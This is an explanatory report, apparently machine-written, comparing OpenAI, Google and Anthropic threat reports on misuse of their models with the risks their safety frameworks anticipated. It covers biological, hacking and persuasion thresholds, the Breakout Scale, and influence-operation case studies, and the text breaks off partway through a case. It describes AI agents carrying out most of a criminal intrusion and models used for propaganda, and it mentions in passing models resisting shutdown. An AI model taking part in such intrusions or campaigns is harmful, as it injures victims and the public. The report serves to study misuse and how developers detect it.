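# What AI developers' reports on misuse revealed, compared with the threats their safety frameworks anticipated

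## What are threat reports and safety frameworks, and how can they be compared?

Companies that build large AI models publish two kinds of document about misuse of their models. A safety framework is a policy that names the severe risks a developer tests for and the safeguards each level of risk requires. A threat report describes malicious users the developer detected and banned. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) have published both. Their first frameworks date from 2023 and 2024 and cover misuse the companies feared. Their threat reports, which began in 2024, describe hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and some work on weapons. Comparing the two shows only roughly how well the developers' fears matched what people did with the models, because the companies wrote the documents for different purposes.

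### Frameworks, usage policies and threat reports

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have revised the text since, but the frameworks work in similar ways. Each company starts with a threat model, a scenario that states who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from an AI model. For example, an untrained person might make a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's guidance. The company uses the threat model to set a threshold, the level of AI capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Staff test new AI models against this threshold. If a model reaches it, the company is supposed to add protection, such as a classifier (a separate model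 that screens requests and answers for prohibited content) or tighter security against theft of the model.

A safety framework's threshold applies to a model rather than to an incident of misuse. Testers can find that a model has passed the threshold before anyone has misused it, and a scammer can steal a pensioner's savings using a model that is far below it.

A safety framework tracks only a few very large harms. The usage policy, the rules a customer accepts when opening an account, bans far more conduct. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article in the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, lists conduct that can get users of the three services into trouble: hacking, fraud, impersonation, spreading malware, invading privacy, abusive content about children, support for terrorism, building weapons and encouraging self-harm. Users can also lose a ChatGPT account for sharing it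 improperly, or a Claude account for opening it from a country Anthropic does not serve.

The companies rewrite these rules often. Anthropic announced an update on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, that covers deceptive campaigns, election interference, weapons development and surveillance. The company described most of the changes as clarifications, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia vote data behind paywall* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI's new policies, effective 20 November, restrict using its models' outputs to train substitute models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is illicit when done covertly and without permission.

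Threat reports are based on developers' usage policies, and only incidentally on their safety frameworks. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) states that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, all of which had violated its usage policies. Much of the misuse in threat reports is therefore of a kind that the frameworks were never meant to cover.

### The reports so far

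The main publications, with the later and smaller disclosures included, are these.

- OpenAI, 2024: the first report in February; *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, with five case studies, in May; *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* on 9 October.
- OpenAI, 2025: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February; *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, with ten cases, in June; a further report under the same title on 7 October.
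- OpenAI, 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* on 25 February; a June report on Chinese-linked operations aimed at American debates about AI, which includes the case study *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign*; a disclosure about scammers in Cambodia, which TechRadar covered on 6 August in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*; *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* on 25 August; a report on Russian and Iranian front operations on 8 October, which CNA covered in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*; and a note on distillation on 20 November, the subject of OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.
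- Google, through its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers: January 2025; November 2025; an update in February 2026, which iAfrica summarised in *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*; May 2026; and two editions of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, "From Prompting to Autonomy" on 8 September 2026 and "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" on 16 November.
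- Anthropic: March, August and November 2025, then *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 10 September 2026.

Threat reports differ in scope and format. Google's two autumn trackers cover misuse of Gemini and of tools Google does not make, so they are not limited to users Google has banned. During 2026, OpenAI moved towards short pieces that each cover one operation. Anthropic's September report is long and covers seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026.

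The number of pages a threat report gives to a kind of misuse doesn't show how common that misuse is. In Anthropic's PDF, influence operations take up about forty pages, cyber operations nearly as many, biological misuse ten, and scams and fraud four. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. OpenAI published cases on some 40 networks in its first twenty months of reporting, whereas OKdiario reported that by late 2026 OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation alone. A network can contain many accounts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the published cases are clearly a small,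 hand-picked sample.

### How a case travels from detection to publication

Anthropic describes a six-step procedure on its *Threat Intelligence* page: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. The first lead can come from automated detection tools, staff who enforce the usage policy, outside intelligence partners, or public information.

Investigators then work out what the account holder was doing. They usually have to look outside the company's own systems early on, because a developer directly sees only what passes through its own model and has to reconstruct the rest from the open web or from partners. OpenAI's August 2026 case began with social media posts, written with ChatGPT, that promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. Investigators checked a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of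 work published elsewhere. OpenAI's models had not written the site's articles. Sometimes the activity outside a developer's systems involves a competitor's model. In October 2025, OpenAI described a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

The next step is attribution, a judgement, with a stated confidence, of who is behind an operation. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI banned accounts that "likely originated in China". The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, and their requests were full of terms that people around China's public security system use, such as risk assessments of public opinion about protests. OpenAI inferred that the accounts were likely supporting work in line with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but went no further because it could not establish which institution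 the operators belonged to. It also found that one account on X had posted images shared by accounts from an earlier operation, but judged this too little evidence to link the two operations.

Anthropic gives each threat actor it tracks (a person or group carrying out malicious activity) a GTG number, such as GTG-1002, so its analysts can follow the same actor across cases without identifying who it is. Identifying hackers has become harder. Investigators used to treat skill as a clue, since only a well-funded service could run certain campaigns. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because individuals with AI tools had sustained campaigns that until recently required a skilled team.

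The company then bans the accounts, sometimes wrongly. Kiến Thức reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse" after he had posted about taking control of his own television. 机器之心 later described what appears to be the same case, reporting that OpenAI restored the account after eleven days and apologised. A ban also doesn't end an operation, since people come back with new accounts or move to another service.

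After the ban, the company uses what it learned to adjust its classifiers and policies, and shares the findings with others when it sees a reason to. OpenAI argued in February 2025 that such findings are most valuable to hosting providers and software developers upstream of it and to social media platforms downstream. As a last step, the company may publish a report.

### Five points of comparison

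We can compare a case of misuse with a threat model by asking the same five questions of both: who did it, what task the AI did, how much it did without a human, how much difference it made (its uplift), and what harm followed. OpenAI's August 2026 report covers most of these under the headings actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. This comparison adds the questions about independence and uplift because the threat models depend on them.

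Describing an actor means describing their resources and skill as much as their identity. The actors in Anthropic's September report range from politically motivated individuals to criminals, commercial spyware vendors and suspected state groups. A comparison also has to separate the AI's task from the wider operation. If a gang breaks into a bank and uses a chatbot to polish the ransom note, the AI's task was to polish the note.

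An agent is an AI model that uses tools and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human input. The AI's independence can range from answering a question for a person who then does the work to acting as an agent for a person who only picks a target and comes back for the results. Anthropic placed a majority of the hacking operations in its September report near the more independent end, with AI executing or coordinating the work while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

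Uplift is the extra speed, scale or skill a person gains from AI over what they could do without it. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without AI, so every statement about uplift in a threat report is an estimate, usually given in words rather than numbers. It also helps to distinguish doing a familiar task faster from doing one that was previously beyond them, since most of the fear behind the frameworks concerns the second.

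Each kind of misuse needs its own measure of harm. Hacking is measured by the number of victims and stolen records, and fraud by the sums of money involved, when they are known. OpenAI rates influence operations (efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them) from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The perpetrators' own claims are poor evidence of harm. CNA reported that in the Russian operation of October 2026, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

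"More mundane" means below the anticipated scenario on one of these points, and "more advanced" means above it. In an invented example, a framework anticipates a lone amateur who uses a chatbot's answers to write malicious software he could never have written himself, and cuts the power to a city. The developer instead finds three experienced extortionists who use an AI agent to attack a chain of dental clinics. The agent breaks in and copies the files of 9,000 patients overnight. A year earlier, the same kind of job took the men three weeks by hand.

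| Point | Anticipated | Observed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it | One amateur | Three experienced criminals | Different; more mundane if the fear was of amateurs |
| Task of the AI | Help to write new malicious software | An ordinary break-in and theft of files | More mundane |
| Work without a human | None; it answered questions | Nearly all of the intrusion | More advanced |
| Uplift | A new ability | A familiar job, much faster | More mundane in skill, more advanced in speed |
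| Harm | A city without power | Stolen patient records | Much more mundane |

These comparisons can't sensibly be combined into a single score. The case exceeds the scenario on independence but falls far short of it on harm, and a summary that gave only one of those results would mislead. The first row is also hard to score because actors have no natural ranking. A skilled group is more dangerous in itself, but an amateur who achieves the same result has had more help from the AI.

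The main caution in comparing threat reports with safety frameworks is that a framework covers scenarios a company chose because they would be unacceptably harmful, not because it expected them to be common. A developer that tests for help with biological weapons has not predicted that many customers will ask for it, and a year of reports full of spam and romance scams doesn't refute its framework. Safeguards also affect what the reports show. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra protections against that use. The absence of cases could mean that the protections worked, that hackers preferred less restrictive models, or that some hacking went unnoticed.

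## What misuse did the developers anticipate?

OpenAI staff, including some who later founded Anthropic, helped forecast the misuse of AI years before any developer had a safety framework. Those forecasts covered phishing, propaganda, surveillance and drone attacks. The frameworks are far narrower, describing a few scenarios in biology, hacking and, at some companies for part of the time, persuasion. Whether a case of misuse counts as anticipated therefore depends a good deal on which document we compare it with.

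### Forecasts from before the frameworks

The oldest and broadest forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), whose 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later founders of Anthropic. The paper argued mainly that AI would make attacks cheaper. If software takes over work that used to need skilled people, more people can afford to attack, and each of them can attack more targets. The paper also expected new kinds of attack, better aimed and harder to attribute. Its examples included phishing messages tailored to each victim, automated searches for software flaws, weaponised drones, faked video, and governments using AI to sift data on their own citizens.

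Threat reports should show whether some of these predictions came true, such as small groups doing work that once took a larger team, or tailored phishing becoming common. They are a poor test of the drone scenarios, because a chatbot company would learn of a drone attack only if somebody had used its chatbot to prepare it.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to make influence operations cheaper, which would draw in new actors, including firms that sell propaganda. They thought operators would produce more text and try new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. They also expected the text to become more persuasive, and harder to detect because operators would no longer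 need to paste the same message everywhere. Developers can see hired propagandists and automated conversations among their users, but the prediction about persuasiveness is much harder to check because they can't see whether readers changed their minds.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. Testers found that GPT-4 could draft phishing messages and explain some software flaws, but that it was no better than existing tools for scouting a network or exploiting a vulnerability. OpenAI judged that the model could shorten the research needed to build a weapon but was not enough by itself to let someone build one. Because these are claims about one model at a known date, they are the easiest of the early predictions to test against the reports of 2024. The system card also covered conventional weapons and the risk that people would use the model to identify private individuals,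 but OpenAI included neither subject in the safety framework it published nine months later.

### Which version applied to which reports

A threat report can fairly be compared only with expectations its publisher had already written down. The companies revised their frameworks often, so the right version differs from report to report. The dates below come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's documents and, for Google, the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

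| Threat reports | Framework in force |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 to February 2025 | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 onwards | Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 |
| Google, January 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, May 2024 |
| Google, November 2025 and February 2026 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Google, May to November 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
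| Anthropic, March 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, October 2024 |
| Anthropic, August and November 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |

Version 2.2 still applied when the earliest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the existing labels in November, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows.

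### How severe a harm had to be

OpenAI set a very high threshold for the risks its framework covered. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the dollar figure and specified the human toll as the death or grave injury of thousands.

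If a gang used a chatbot to steal $1,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners, it would take $100 million. OpenAI would ban the gang under its usage policy, but the threshold in its safety framework is "hundreds of billions" of dollars. That means at least $200 billion, or 2,000 times what the gang stole.

In 2025 OpenAI also published five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely and tests every major model for it:

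- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in harm above the bar.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or as that kind of actor.
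- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Even an old crime passes the "net new" test if AI lets a new kind of person commit it, or lets the same person commit it on a new scale. The gang's crime in the example might well pass this test, but it would fail the severity test.

OpenAI said that experience with released models was an important source of information about existing risks, but that a risk might need significant safeguards even if the harm had never happened. Its framework was therefore meant to address harms before they appeared in threat reports.

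### Four levels in 2023, two in 2025

OpenAI's 2023 framework is the most useful for this comparison because it described mild misuse as well as catastrophe. It graded each kind of risk, including that from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, at four levels.

| Level | CBRN weapons | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Help with non-programming work such as translation | Equal to a low-quality article |
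| Medium | Better help for existing experts in making a known threat | Large time savings for operators on key tasks, for example more than twofold | Equal to typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Anyone with basic training can create a threat, or an expert can develop a new one | The model alone develops high-value attacks on well-defended targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Equal to "a country-wide change agent" |
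| Critical | Anyone can create a known threat, an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one, or the model with tools does all the work | The model alone finds and exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in all software, or invents and executes new attacks given only a goal | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under its December 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model if safeguards brought its risk down to Medium or below. OpenAI wrote that a model with Medium persuasion risk would give significant help with biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and "typical scams or spear phishers", comparable to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. In its description of Low risk for hacking, it observed that tasks such as translation were a sizeable bottleneck for attackers. OpenAI had therefore already described a good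 deal of everyday misuse and decided that the risk was acceptable.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework, explaining that they had played no part in its operational work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that they had still helped readers think about what different models could do. The two remaining levels describe only severe risks. A phishing case is far less serious than anything described in the 2025 text, but the 2023 text describes such a case fairly accurately.

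### Biology: a novice makes a known weapon

In biology, all three companies feared much the same scenario, in which someone with a little scientific training uses a model to make a known biological weapon and many people die.

Anthropic's September 2023 policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Limited abilities to act autonomously could also put a model there. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the misuse threshold to significant help to individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining CBRN weapons and then deploying them. In March 2025 it added a higher threshold for models that would substantially help a state weapons programme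 with moderate resources and its own experts.

The May 2025 revision did not change the biological scenario but narrowed the security rules for ASL-3, shortly before Anthropic first activated that level's protections. Version 3, of February 2026, was a larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports. It also distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones.

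Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In May 2024 it set two for biology, one for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat and one for models that could significantly help an expert develop a novel one. The February 2025 version of its framework replaced these with a single scenario that defined the attacker by resources instead of expertise, in which an actor with few resources gains a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, the actor has low to medium resources and the test is whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

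A model reaches OpenAI's 2025 High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that would enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so help can count even if a rival's chatbot would offer the same help today. At this level, OpenAI expected more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups. At the Critical level, where a model could enable an expert to create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, OpenAI wrote of millions of deaths.

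OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its closely tracked risks in 2025. It reasoned that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

A threat report could confirm part of the biological scenario by describing a novice who made real progress with a model's help. A lack of such cases would be only weak evidence against the scenario.

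### Hacking: automation, and the loss of bottlenecks

The cyber scenarios differed more from one company to the next, and OpenAI's were the most detailed. A model reaches OpenAI's 2025 High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI feared that such a model would lead to more attacks of existing kinds, enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

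A model with tools meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. In 2023 the first condition covered "all software projects", so the 2025 wording is easier to meet. OpenAI warned that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model that the company placed at this level.

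OpenAI also anticipated attacks by agents. In 2025 it listed "Long-range Autonomy" as a subject for research. The term meant a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, the long sequence of actions needed for something like a cyberattack, including tricking people. The company had not yet worked out the threat model well enough to track this ability separately.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, gives a better idea of where it would place an ordinary criminal campaign. The framework has three tiers for hacking. The lowest covers material technical assistance to active operations that use known methods, such as coordinated campaigns against several organisations. The second begins where a model gives substantial new ability to small organisations, for example by automating a whole attack. A criminal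 group can therefore use a model to help attack many victims while the model is still in the lowest tier.

Anthropic decided in October 2024 not to set a formal threshold for hacking. Instead, it listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation. It thought they could pose serious risks, but did not yet know at what point a model would need stronger safeguards, or which ones. The severe threats it had in mind were destructive attacks, chains of zero-days, complex malicious software, and large intrusions that defenders would struggle to notice. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities and to consider limiting access to its strongest models. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a catalogue entry on the October 2024 version, names only CBRN weapons and autonomous research as triggers for ASL-3. The relevant expectation for the hacking cases that Anthropic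 published in 2025 is therefore this description of its concerns, which set no threshold.

Google's first framework, published in May 2024, came closest to describing ordinary cybercrime. One of its two cyber thresholds was a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The other was a model that enabled an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one on critical national infrastructure. In February 2025 Google added a test of whether a model cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By September it had merged its cyber thresholds into one about help that adds expected harm at a severe scale, with wording similar to the biological threshold. This change makes the framework harder to compare with reported misuse, because an outsider can see whether a gang attacked a poorly defended clinic but cannot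 calculate expected harm.

### Persuasion: OpenAI removed it, Google added it

In 2023 OpenAI considered persuasion serious enough to track alongside weapons and hacking. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, such as a long private conversation or a polished podcast, while a model could produce any content within its ability at almost no cost. OpenAI thought a model at the High level could dramatically affect elections, and one at the Critical level would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. The company also worked through an example in which a new model scores High. OpenAI would delay its release until safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium, and would protect the model from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation groups.

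OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said the framework covered risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It didn't say which criterion persuasion failed, but severity and immediacy are the most likely, since a propaganda campaign has no obvious death toll and public opinion usually shifts slowly. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content.

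Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That describes the framework fairly, but OpenAI kept its bans on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it continued to investigate influence operations. The framework mentions those investigations and links to the February 2025 threat report. OpenAI did not defend removing the risk from the framework by arguing that the campaigns it had caught were harmless. Still, the decision left much of OpenAI's public reporting on this danger to its threat reports, although the company had once planned to measure the danger before release.

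Google did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The first version had covered autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. The new threshold concerned models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The actor could be anyone with access to such a model. The harm had to be severe, so an ordinary network of fake accounts would fall below the threshold unless it changed people's beliefs or behavior in a high-stakes setting.

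Google DeepMind (2026) still called this threshold exploratory in March 2026. By then, its researchers had developed a way to measure manipulation with human volunteers. They recorded each volunteer's attitude and randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups. One group received material without AI, another used a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, and the third used a model explicitly instructed to do so. The researchers then measured the volunteers' attitudes and behaviour. This addresses one objection to tracking persuasion, that nobody can measure it, although the results may not predict how a campaign fares on a crowded social network.

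OpenAI brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI sets no tiers for the risk and argues that monitoring after release often addresses it better than testing before release. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the subject too poorly understood to make a commitment.

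### What the frameworks left out

None of the three companies wrote a threshold for fraud, surveillance or conventional weapons. The severity bar explains most of these omissions. Fraud usually does its damage through many small losses, and most of the harm from surveillance can't be counted in deaths or dollars. Conventional weapons can kill many people, but a framework meant to identify new routes to catastrophe is unlikely to start with them. Fraud came closest to being included, since OpenAI mentioned scams in 2023. The 2018 and 2023 forecasts had discussed some of these misuses, so their absence from the frameworks doesn't mean that they surprised the companies.

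Most thresholds are hard to test because they are conditional claims that a certain harm becomes more likely if a model can do a certain thing. A threat report can show that someone used a model to do that thing, which is good evidence that the model has reached the threshold, but it can't show that a model hasn't reached it. OpenAI did make one unconditional claim in April 2025, when it wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. A single catastrophic case that depended on one of those models would have refuted that claim.

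The table gives the scenario each company wrote down for each harm, with the early forecasts for comparison.

| Harm | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Forecasts, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Someone with basic technical training makes and deploys a weapon; from March 2025, also a state programme gains substantial help | A non-expert makes a known threat or an expert a novel one; later, an actor with limited resources causes mass harm | A novice makes a known threat; at the worst, an expert or the model itself creates a new one and millions die | GPT-4 shortens research but is not enough by itself |
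| Hacking | Under study from 2024, with no formal threshold: destructive attacks, zero-days, large hidden intrusions | Automated attacks on weakly defended organisations; an amateur disrupts infrastructure; later, severe harm from high-impact attacks | In 2023, also faster work for ordinary operators; from 2025, automated operations at scale, then zero-days in critical systems | Tailored phishing, automated discovery of flaws, cheaper attacks by more people |
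| Persuasion and influence operations | Acknowledged in 2024, with no commitment | No threshold until September 2025; then, large changes of belief in high-stakes settings | From 2023, a model sways elections or convinces almost anyone; removed in April 2025; later listed again without tiers | More actors, propaganda for hire, personal chatbots, text that is harder to detect |
| Fraud | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold; "typical scams" mentioned under Medium persuasion in 2023 | Tailored phishing at scale |
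| Surveillance | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Governments analyse data on their citizens; users identify private individuals |
| Conventional weapons | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Weaponised drones; help with research on weapons |

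## Did AI make covert influence operations as powerful as feared?

In 2023 OpenAI worried about a model persuasive enough to sway elections. Since then, developers have exposed dozens of influence operations that used AI, and most reached almost nobody. The few that found a real audience usually had a radio station, an editor who accepted their articles, staff on the ground, or another way to reach people. Experiments show that AI can be highly persuasive, but the people in them had agreed to take part, and propagandists can rarely count on that kind of attention.

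### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 and published it with Brookings. He is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The scale has six categories:

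- **Category 1:** the material stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** it appears on several platforms without catching on, or spreads between communities on a single platform.
- **Category 3:** it appears on several platforms and spreads among genuine users there.
- **Category 4:** it leaves social media, and mainstream outlets carry it.
- **Category 5:** politicians, celebrities or other public figures amplify it.
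- **Category 6:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Investigators rate an operation by the furthest spread they can document and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. A forged recording could reach Category 4 if newspapers reported it as genuine, even if few listeners believed it. A private conversation that won over a voter would rank at the bottom of the scale.

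### OpenAI's cases up to August 2026

None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rose above Category 2. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a company in Israel. Researchers already knew some of them well. The Russian operation Doppelganger imitates real news websites to undermine support for Ukraine, and Meta had called the Chinese network Spamouflage the largest covert influence operation it had ever disrupted, according to Michigan Public (2024). The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, proofread, translate and fix simple code. Nimmo already saw distribution as their main obstacle.

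The 2025 cases covered more tactics, but most had equally small audiences. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" posted short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. The operators often generated both a post and its replies, so that the post seemed to have started a discussion. They also wrote critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then had ChatGPT write an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. KIOS reported that they also used ChatGPT for a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation, and that the steps in the review closely matched what OpenAI saw on social media.

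OpenAI put another campaign, "Nine-emdash Line", in Category 2 even though it posted many comments on several platforms. On X and Instagram, the only accounts that replied to or reposted its material often belonged to the same network.

"Stop News", the probably Russian operation that wrote prompts for other companies' video generators, did better with video than with text. OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos, presented by an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views in total, and the most popular had 63,300. OpenAI found no sign that other users had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. In October 2024, OpenAI had placed the operation in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships".

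One operation from early 2025, which OpenAI called "Sponsored Discontent", did get its articles published by news sites in Latin America. The Chinese-speaking operators generated the articles in Spanish. OpenAI found that they almost always ran under a person's name, sometimes with a Chinese company in the byline. The operation also posted short English comments attacking a Chinese dissident, through accounts that posed as Americans or Indians.

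In February 2026 OpenAI described what it called China's "Cyber Special Operations". A person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI had banned the user, but that could hardly stop an effort of this size.

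The same report covered Rybar, a Russian military blog with a large following of its own. One of its posts written with ChatGPT drew 150,000 views on X, according to *Russia runs ChatGPT-powered propaganda farms to target Africa*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Users also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The proposal combined online campaigns with networks of local agents and mass events.

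Two Chinese-linked campaigns followed in June 2026. OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in Category 1 because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no response. It falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, but no genuine account with a large following repeated the claim. The other campaign concerned American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an apparently new tactic in which the operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They were in effect trying to reach the influencer's audience, but OpenAI found no meaningful breakout.

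The International Burke Institute, the supposed research body that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, borrowed articles and also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that none of them had heard of the institute. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels had some 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

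### The first Category 5 operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that both did much better. OpenAI called the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of an organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operation's main aim was actually to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

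Real people did much of the center's work. The operators hired Latin Americans who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), citing NBC News, reported that the operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports about the center's salaries, hiring and dismissals, from which OpenAI inferred that they controlled it.

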